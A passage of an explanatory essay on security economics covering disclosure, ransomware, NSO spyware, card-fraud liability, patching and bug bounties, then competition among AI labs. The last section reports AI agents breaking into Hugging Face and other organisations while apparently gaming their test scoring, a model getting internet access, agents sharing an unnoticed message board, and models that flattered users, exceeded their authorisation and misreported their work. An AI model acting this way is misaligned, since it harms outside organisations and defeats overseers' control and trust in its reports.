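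Published code is also a poor guide to actual attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that attackers never use many published exploits, and that many attacks rely on unpublished code.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study, tested the policy question more directly by comparing vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed to everyone with those they had disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks did not change, according to a summary by Temple University. Attackers used the fully disclosed vulnerabilities earlier and more intensely, then stopped sooner.

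If that is right, full disclosure helps owners who patch at once, because the danger passes sooner, but hurts those who need two months to patch. However, the flaws that researchers publish in full may differ from those they report quietly, which could weaken the comparison.

Publication can also hurry vendors into writing patches, but their customers still have to install them. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) combined estimates of how quickly attackers write exploits and how quickly owners patch. The share of systems open to attack in its model peaks at 41% after 55 days and then declines slowly. The model covers only the minority of vulnerabilities that are disclosed before a patch exists. In the model, faster exploit writing would increase the danger much more than faster patch writing would reduce it. This makes sense if slow installation is the main obstacle, since a patch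 that is ready a week earlier does little for an owner who waits months to install it.

### Ransomware as a service

WannaCry earned its makers only about $140,000. They asked for $300 at first and had no good way to tell which victims had paid. Criminal gangs have since earned far more by dividing up the work, an arrangement known as ransomware as a service. Developers write the program that encrypts files and run the website where victims negotiate and pay. Other criminals, called affiliates, choose the victims and install the program. Affiliates don't have to break in themselves, because they can buy access from brokers who have already entered a network.

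The developers of LockBit, for several years the most active of these services, took 20% of each ransom and left the affiliate 80%. US prosecutors estimated in 2024 that victims had paid at least $500m and the main developer had received at least $100m of it. He earned money from other people's attacks, so he had good reason to make his program easy to use. Affiliates could also move to a rival service, so developers had to compete on price and quality, as other software companies do.

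Access has become cheap. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Darkweb IQ, a crime prevention firm, which found that the average price for access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,565. At LockBit's rates an affiliate would keep

80% × $59,565 = $47,652,

so he would recover the average price of access if only one victim in about 108 paid. He has other costs, and Darkweb IQ says that much of the cheap access is of limited use. Even so, the calculation helps explain why people with modest skills find the business attractive.

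Criminals cannot take each other to court, which limits how well this market works. In March 2024 an affiliate complained that the developers of the ALPHV service had disappeared with an entire $22m ransom from the American payment processor Change Healthcare. Victims have a similar problem, because gangs that promise to delete stolen data often keep it. The Record's experts thought fewer companies were paying partly because they had learned this.

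Ransomware is older than cryptocurrency. In 1989 the author of one program told his victims to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Later gangs used prepaid vouchers, which were practical only for small sums. Bitcoin lets a victim send millions of dollars abroad within an hour or so, and no bank can refuse or reverse the payment. Without something like it, gangs would have found large ransoms much harder to collect. According to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) from Chainalysis, gangs still mostly use bitcoin, although every transfer is publicly recorded. The company adds up transfers to accounts it has linked to gangs.

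Chainalysis's first count of ransom payments for 2025 was about $820m, about 1% more than its first count of $813m for 2024. It later raised the 2024 total to $892m as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 total to reach $900m, which would also be a rise of about 1%. The current totals show a fall of 8%, but they compare a first count for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Both years were well below the record of about $1.25bn in 2023.

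The true totals are probably higher, because tracing firms report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, as Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*. The share of victims who pay is even less certain. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites Chainalysis figures showing a fall from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. But the number of claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and gangs have reason to exaggerate their successes, so the share who paid may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

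Ransoms are also a small part of the harm. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $2.5bn in economic damage, about three times as much as all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year.

### Spyware for governments

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. In 2019 Pegasus could infect a phone through a WhatsApp call even if the phone's owner didn't answer. WhatsApp discovered that about 1,400 people in 20 countries had been targets, including journalists and human rights activists, and it sued NSO. Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reported NSO's reply that it sold its technology to licensed agencies to fight terrorism and serious crime, and that those agencies chose the targets. In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had itself broken American hacking laws, because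 the attacks had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers.

A jury then awarded WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Shrinks $167 Million Punitive Award in WhatsApp Case*. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4m. The remaining total was roughly $3,200 for each phone attacked, all awarded to Meta rather than to the phones' owners. She also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp users again. NSO had said that a ban could "force NSO Group out of business", according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, which suggests that the ban threatened the company more than the damages did. However, the ban covers only WhatsApp and does not apply to NSO's customers. NSO has appealed.

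WhatsApp had a commercial reason to defend its users. Hamilton noted that privacy was a large part of its appeal and that faulty encryption would put people off using it. Individual victims have had less success. Attackers used Pegasus at least 226 times against journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. In September 2026 another American judge dismissed the journalists' lawsuit because they had not shown that it belonged in a California court (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*).

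The ban has also been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. It said it had caught NSO creating test accounts and had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to trick users into opening malicious links (Meta, *Fighting Spyware*, 2026). Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided enough clear evidence (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detects spyware for fear of helping spyware makers.

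### What commerce added

Many of these capabilities came from people who were not trying to sell anything, and many tools are still free. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (2020) lists free programs for tasks from scanning networks to sending fake emails. But an exploit becomes less useful as owners install patches, so somebody has to keep finding new ones. Volunteers may leave for paid work, as Metasploit's did in 2008. Governments can afford the work but try to keep the results secret, and a leaked exploit such as EternalBlue comes without updates. A company or gang with paying customers can replace each exploit as it stops working. NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for ways to break into phones that don't rely on WhatsApp.

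Commerce also let people pay for a result without understanding the tool. Someone who ran SATAN in 1995 got a list of security holes but still had to know how to exploit them. A ransomware affiliate can buy access to a victim's network from one criminal and get the program, the payment site and the negotiating service from another. A government with no exploit writers of its own can buy the Pegasus spyware.

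However, sellers are easier to find than leakers. NSO has owners, assets and an address, so a court could at least order it to stop, whereas nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers.

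## Card fraud and patching speed where incentives differed

People who steal from bank accounts are usually harder to find than a spyware company such as NSO, so the loss falls on the customer, the bank or a shop. Judges, regulators and card companies have divided this loss differently across countries and years, often while the technology stayed much the same. These differences come closer than most evidence to isolating the effect of an incentive. How quickly software vendors release patches offers a second test, because some face more rivals or more publicity than others.

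### Disputed withdrawals in America and Europe

In 1980 Dorothy Judd told a New York court that she had not made several cash-machine withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank's experts said she must have made them. The judge believed her and held that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* explains that American banks then had to refund a disputed electronic withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove attempted fraud.

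In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible because the evidence was in the bank's computers. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative.

A customer who complained could even be prosecuted. John Munden, a police constable near Cambridge, came home from holiday to an empty account and disputed six withdrawals worth £460. His bank had him prosecuted for trying to obtain money by deception. The manager who gave technical evidence for the bank had written the system 20 years earlier and still ran it. The bank had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court still convicted Munden, who cleared his name on appeal in 1996.

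In 1992 British customers began a joint lawsuit that grew to 2,000 people claiming £2m from 13 banks (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). Their side hired Ross Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature, and published the results in 1993.

The banks had prepared for attackers with the skills of an intelligence agency, but the thieves Anderson describes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* were mostly ordinary people who took advantage of the banks' mistakes. Some worked for the banks. British banks dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, many of them for petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal a card and PIN about twice every working day.

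Most phantom withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work. The banks argued that a computer fault would have produced them all over the country, so the customer must have been careless. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would produce the same pattern.

Other thefts exploited poor design. One large London bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could change the account number on his own card to someone else's, then withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. A document explaining the trick circulated in British prisons.

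Another bank issued PINs in which the first and last digits added up to the same total as the middle two, so that offline cash machines could check them. Only 670 of the 10,000 four-digit numbers have this property. A thief who knew the rule and had three attempts had about one chance in 223 of guessing correctly, compared with one in 3,333 for an ordinary PIN.

Only the banks could have corrected these mistakes. Anderson thought British banks became careless because they could blame the customer. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Bank staff also knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, which made stealing safer.

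### How strong Anderson's comparison is

Eight years later Anderson wrote that American banks had spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. If so, making banks liable led them to spend their money better and lowered the combined cost of security and fraud. This is the best-known example in the economics of security, but the evidence for it is thin.

The claim that American banks spent less on security rests mainly on one kind of equipment. British banks bought hardware security modules, which Anderson described as a PC in a safe. These handle PINs and secret keys so that the bank's own programmers never see them. Of the at least 1,000 American banks that processed their own transactions, only 300 had installed the modules by late 1990. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the modules chiefly to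 impress a court. That is plausible, but American banks also paid for cameras at cash machines in risky areas such as New York and Los Angeles, and nobody added up either country's total spending.

The claim "suffered less fraud" is even harder to check, because Anderson gave no fraud rates for either country. British banks did not keep central records of complaints, so they may not have known their own rate. In June 1992 the British minister responsible for banks said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the banks raised their figure to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, and finally one in 34,000. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, which would give a customer who used a cash machine once a week for 50 years about a one in four chance of experiencing an error.

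He also worked for one side in the lawsuit, and customers with a grievance were an important source of his cases. *Information Security Economics*, which he later wrote with Tyler Moore, is more cautious and says only that the British fraud "may have been" a moral-hazard effect.

Countries differed in technology as well as liability. Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of the money its cash machines paid out, partly because the machines were generally disconnected from the banks' computers at weekends. A gang could copy one card several times and empty the account from several machines before anyone noticed.

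Evidence from Norway supports Anderson better, because banks there had spent millions on smartcards and their customers still reported phantom withdrawals. In one case a thief took 18,000 kroner with a card that should have allowed no more than 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation but refused to pay the rest, even though the excess withdrawal showed that something in its own system had failed. The central bank and the banking ombudsman sided with the bank.

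American banks lost only about $15,000 a year each to false refund claims. Visa and Mastercard had about 10,000 member banks in the United States, so the national cost could have been around $150m. This was still far less than British bankers feared when they predicted that a refund rule would cause an avalanche of false claims.

### Chip cards in American shops

American card companies later moved liability again. Until then, when a criminal copied a card's magnetic strip and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. A chip makes such copying much less useful because it produces a new code for each purchase. But banks had little reason to issue chip cards that shops couldn't read, and shops had little reason to buy new terminals while the banks were paying for the fraud.

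On 1 October 2015 the main card networks changed their contracts so that if a criminal used a copy of a chip card in a shop that could not read chips, the shop or its bank bore the loss. The networks eventually gave petrol stations until April 2021 because replacing their pumps was expensive. British shops had adopted chip technology more than a decade earlier, so the change mainly tested the effect of the incentive, not of the technology.

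Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had switched to chips was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This figure excludes shops that had not switched, where criminals could still use copied cards. The Federal Reserve's estimates cover all shops and also include fraud over the internet and by telephone.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
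| Remote | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.08bn | $7.48bn |

In-person fraud fell by 21%, but remote fraud rose by 34%, and the total rose by almost 6%. Some of the remote fraud would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. Criminals probably also moved online as copied cards became less useful, since a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website. Online shops already bore much of the cost of remote fraud, so they had the incentive to stop it but lacked a tool as good as the chip.

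### Refunds for British scam victims

Liability is harder to assign when scam victims send the money themselves. A criminal may pose as the victim's bank, as a builder who is owed money or as someone selling a car. British banks traditionally owed no refund because the customer had authorised the payment. From 2019 many followed a voluntary code, but they applied it unevenly.

On 7 October 2024 Britain's payments regulator made it compulsory to refund fraud victims for most domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it each pay half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, and it can usually deduct up to £100. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it just before the rule took effect, after payment firms complained about the possible cost.

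Charging the receiving bank was the more important change. A scammer needs an account to collect the money, and the victim's bank has no control over who opens accounts at other banks. The receiving bank can check new customers and freeze suspicious deposits, but it previously bore little of the loss.

The rule moved costs from victims to banks. The regulator said victims got back 86% of the money in claims the rule covered during its first three months. Victims had recovered 62% of all such losses in 2023, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same payments.

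The rule's effect on fraud is less clear. According to the trade association UK Finance, cases fell 20%, from 232,429 in 2023 to 185,733 in 2024, while losses fell only 2%, from £459.7m to £450.7m. The rule applied for less than three months of 2024, but banks had known for more than a year that it was coming. In the first half of 2025, cases fell 8% from a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5m, largely because of investment scams. The banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large ones, or criminals may have turned to richer victims. These figures cannot show how much fraud there would have been without the rule, because they include no comparison with a similar country that kept its old rules.

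Banks also control only part of the problem. UK Finance traced about 70% of the cases in 2024 to online sources such as social media and fake advertisements. Technology companies could remove the fraudulent material but paid none of the refunds. In November 2025, negotiators for a new EU payments law provisionally agreed that online platforms should compensate banks if the platforms leave such material up after being told about it.

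The card cases support Varian's view that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk. British cash-machine customers bore losses they could not prevent, and making them pay did not make the machines safer. American shops could prevent counterfeit fraud by buying a terminal, and the fraud fell once they had to pay for the losses. Varian's view needs qualifying for scams, where several companies can each prevent part of the harm, because making one of them pay for all of it leaves the others with little reason to help.

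### Whether rivals make vendors patch faster

Software vendors usually bear little liability for flaws, but they may still worry about losing customers to a rival. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, tested whether this worry makes vendors release patches sooner. Several vendors often have the same flaw, for instance because they copied the same code, and the number of affected vendors varies by flaw. The researchers used this variation to compare how long vendors took to release a patch when they shared a flaw with more or fewer companies.

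Arora and colleagues separated the effect of sharing a flaw with a competitor from the effect of sharing one with a firm in a completely different market. Customers can see which of two competitors repairs the flaw first, while a firm in a different market cannot take the vendor's customers. The researchers found that vendors patched faster in both cases.

A likely reason for the second effect, which rivalry cannot directly explain, is that once any one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it, find the flaw and exploit it in other vendors' products. A vendor whose product has the same flaw as others therefore has less control over when attackers learn of it.

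This comparison is better than asking whether monopolists write worse software, because the kind of task stays the same while the pressures vary. It isn't an experiment, though, and a flaw in widely shared code may also get more attention from researchers and the press, which could hurry vendors even if none of them competed.

A newer study of web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising, points partly the other way. A working version of *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), which covered patches from 2009 to 2018, found that vendors responded to flaws faster when users were more concentrated in a few browsers. This effect weakened when one vendor became too dominant.

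The two results can both be true, because the first concerns how many vendors share a flaw and the second concerns how users are divided among browsers. A company whose browser has hundreds of millions of users can afford a large security team and has a lot to lose from a scandal, even if it has only two or three serious rivals. The shrinking advantage also fits the history of Internet Explorer after it beat Netscape. But there are few browsers to study, so a change at a single company could influence the second result.

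### Whether publicity makes vendors patch faster

Farmer's reason for releasing SATAN was that only fear makes people fix known holes, and the behaviour of software vendors gives this some support. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. It compared how long vendors took to patch flaws that were public with how long they took while the flaws were still secret.

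They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Suppose a vendor has a hypothetical 1% chance each day of finishing a patch for a secret flaw. It then has an even chance of finishing within 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that period falls to about 27 days.

The estimate is less certain because researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Disclosure would look less effective than it is if someone published a flaw because the vendor had ignored it for months, and more effective if the vendor already had a patch almost ready. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, to plot a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unpatched after a given time.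 The curve alone can mislead, because researchers may keep quiet about the most dangerous flaws and vendors may repair those first. Arora and colleagues adjusted for the severity of each flaw but could not remove every difference between disclosed and undisclosed flaws.

The period is also more than two decades old, and reporting practices have changed. Researchers now commonly report a flaw to the vendor privately and set a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. It reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This suggests that a credible deadline can speed up fixes without immediate publication. However, Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and many companies were improving their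 patching in those years anyway.

Some experts doubted that finding and patching flaws was worth the trouble. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that large programs contain so many flaws that removing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. If he was right, publishing a flaw mainly helped attackers. Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* reports that later data went against this view, because attacks increased at first after disclosure but the number of reported vulnerabilities declined over time. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that people were discovering fewer flaws in the core of OpenBSD, a free operating system, than they had six years earlier. Anderson compared such software to wine that improves with age. But OpenBSD's volunteers were unusually careful about security, and a product that keeps gaining new features may not improve in the same way.

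These studies help explain how competition can discourage care before a product goes on sale and encourage quick repairs afterwards. Before release, the market for lemons gives vendors little reason to be careful. Once a flaw is public, customers can see which vendors have fixed it and how long they took, so the lemons problem partly disappears, at least for that flaw. The model in *Sell First, Fix Later* also links buggy early releases to heavy investment in patches.

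### What investors and victims do with bad news

If investors expected flaws to cost a vendor money, its share price should fall when a flaw became public. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested this in a 2007 study of nearly 150 announcements of flaws. On the day of an announcement, the vendor's shares fell on average by about 0.6% more than the movement of the whole market would have predicted, a loss of $60m for a company worth $10bn.

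The fall in share price was larger for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. Vendors therefore lost the most value when customers had reason to be unhappy and could switch to a competitor. The risk of such a loss gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly, but also to keep researchers quiet until they have. Some of the announcements came from newspapers, which tend to report the worst flaws, so the average fall for all vulnerabilities is probably smaller. The share price also reflects what investors expect the vendor to lose, which may be much less than what its customers lose.

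Breach notification laws use publicity in a similar way. California began requiring companies in 2003 to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and by 2018 every American state had such a law. These laws can reduce harm in two ways. They give companies a reason to protect data, since a breach means paying for notification letters and facing angry customers, and they give customers a chance to cancel their cards or watch their accounts.

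States passed their laws on different dates, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't yet. Using identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known, so the reduction in all identity theft would be about 2%.

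The true effect could be larger than the estimate for two reasons. A letter about a breach may prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, which makes the law look less effective. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in Texas, which reduces the difference between the states. However, economists have shown since about 2020 that the usual way of comparing early and late adopters can give misleading results when a law's effect changes over time. The estimate is best read as evidence of a small benefit of uncertain size.

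The weak result makes sense if people can do little with the information. Someone whose Social Security number has leaked cannot easily get a new one and often cannot tell which of several companies lost it.

### Bug bounties

Vendors can also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in their products to them before the flaws become public. Netscape offered one in 1995, but the practice became common only later. According to Anderson, researchers in the early 2000s could sell reports of flaws to firms such as iDefense and TippingPoint, which told the vendor and sold their own customers early protection. Vendors then set up their own programmes to buy reports directly.

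Competition for software flaws pushed prices up. After the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, more governments began to stockpile vulnerabilities, and companies such as Zerodium bought exploits to sell to them. Some iPhone exploits sold for $1m or more. In 2019 Apple announced rewards of up to $1m for the most dangerous exploits, which can take over a phone without any action by its owner. It raised the maximum to $2m in 2025.

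Most bug reports cost far less. In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied three years of rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. These reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Google patched in Chrome in that period and 24% of those that Mozilla patched in Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as employing one full-time researcher, who would have been unlikely to find as many vulnerabilities.

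This shows that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws, but not that they prevent attacks. To show that, researchers would need to know how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found. Both vendors were also well equipped to use the reports, while a company with too few engineers to fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from paying for more reports.

Money is only part of what attracts people to hunting for software flaws. In a 2021 study of the bounty platform HackerOne, Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated that a 1% increase in rewards produced only 0.1% to 0.2% more reports. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the rewards would bring in about 7% to 15% more. In interviews cited by Anderson, Abdullah Algarni and Yashwant Malaiya found that both curiosity and money motivated prolific bug hunters. Some of the hunters offered a flaw to the vendor first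 and sold it to criminals if the vendor treated them badly.

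## Competition among AI developers, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have compared how quickly many vendors patched hundreds of software flaws. Nobody can do the same for AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The evidence about how competition affects these companies consists mostly of press reports, the companies' own statements and published promises that later changed. The AI evidence also concerns safety more broadly than the earlier cases did, because an AI model can cause harm without anyone attacking it.

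### The launches after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's managers had hurried the release partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Google had a comparable system but had not released it to the public, and its managers told staff that December that mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. A month later, the Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

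Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Within ten days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. The company said it had not fully expected such long conversations, and that it could improve such a product only by letting people use it.

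Google released its own chatbot, Bard, that March. According to the New York Times, two of the employees who reviewed Bard had tried to stop its release because it gave inaccurate and dangerous answers. Google said it had responded to such concerns by releasing Bard as a limited experiment. The newspaper also quoted an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later.

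Schillace's reasoning is close to Anderson's "ship it on Tuesday", and it is good evidence that competition affected the timing. But the chatbots did little lasting harm, and Microsoft could repair Bing for every user at once, so an early release may have been reasonable. The argument for early release is weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, because a later repair does not undo the harm.

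### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week that May, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. One unnamed employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

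In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its next model, o3. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests quicker and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. A computer can run in an hour tests that once took a team several days, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Customers and other outsiders cannot tell what the shorter tests missed, so this is another market in which buyers lack assurance.

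OpenAI itself provided clearer evidence later that month, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. The company had trusted customers' immediate preferences over experts' doubts, which explains the mistake without any pressure to meet a rival's deadline.

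### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out what safeguards its models need. A new clause allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to relax requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

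In 2023 Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one, under which it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

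This argument has some merit. In the rule for delaying a release, *H* is the harm that a delay would prevent, and it falls if customers can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. A rival's release also raises *C*, the profit lost by waiting. The rival's release therefore gives a company both an honest and a selfish reason to lower its standards, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one persuaded it. OpenAI's promise to announce adjustments would help, but OpenAI would still judge whether they were safe.

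These clauses also weaken other companies' promises. If each developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them, even if the others would have preferred to keep it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

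After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. An American senator opened an investigation. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that began in April.

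Commercial haste is a plausible cause of OpenAI's failure to contain the agents, but nobody has shown that it was one. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, which explains their behavior but not the failure to contain them. The blogger thezvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI trained models that were sharing what amounted to a message board, and noticed it only after the intrusion. This suggests poor supervision, but blaming haste would require evidence like Andrew Harris's account of Microsoft, in which a manager refused a safeguard for business reasons.

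The similar failures at Anthropic might mean that competition made both companies careless, or that capable agents are very hard to contain. A comparison with a developer under no commercial pressure would help show which, but no university or charity trains models of this kind.

### The pauses of 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back work that they could have continued. The table lists the main cases.

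| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; a successor came out on 17 November |
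| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next main model | At least six weeks, until January |

The first pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion and also concerned an unreleased model. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributed the pause to risks that OpenAI had found in Astra, its next model. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

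The September pause began after a configuration mistake at OpenAI gave a model in training limited access to the internet. UA.News dates this to 2 September, though other reports give 20 September. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after cutting its most capable models off from the internet during training. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The findings are partly a sign of greater care, because OpenAI had invited such searches, but they also suggest that it resumed before it had finished repairing its defences.

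*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), including honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covered the launch of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved model.

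In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and the cost is hard to estimate from outside. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. Businesses also have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so withdrawing GPT-6.1 may have protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. Customers could observe some of these safety flaws, which makes the market work better than it does for hidden ones.

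When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. At the time, Anthropic was about to go public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic's delay is the better example of restraint, because the company said no incident had forced it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. He said Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and was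 moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

The delay was only partial, since smaller research projects continued and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic could also afford it, having just raised $81.3bn in the largest share offering in history. Microsoft also had money to spare when it halted development in 2002, which suggests that firms find it easier to be careful when they are not fighting to survive.

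Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages others to race too.

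### Calls for a shared limit

Employees had already argued that no company could slow down by itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI might soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause.

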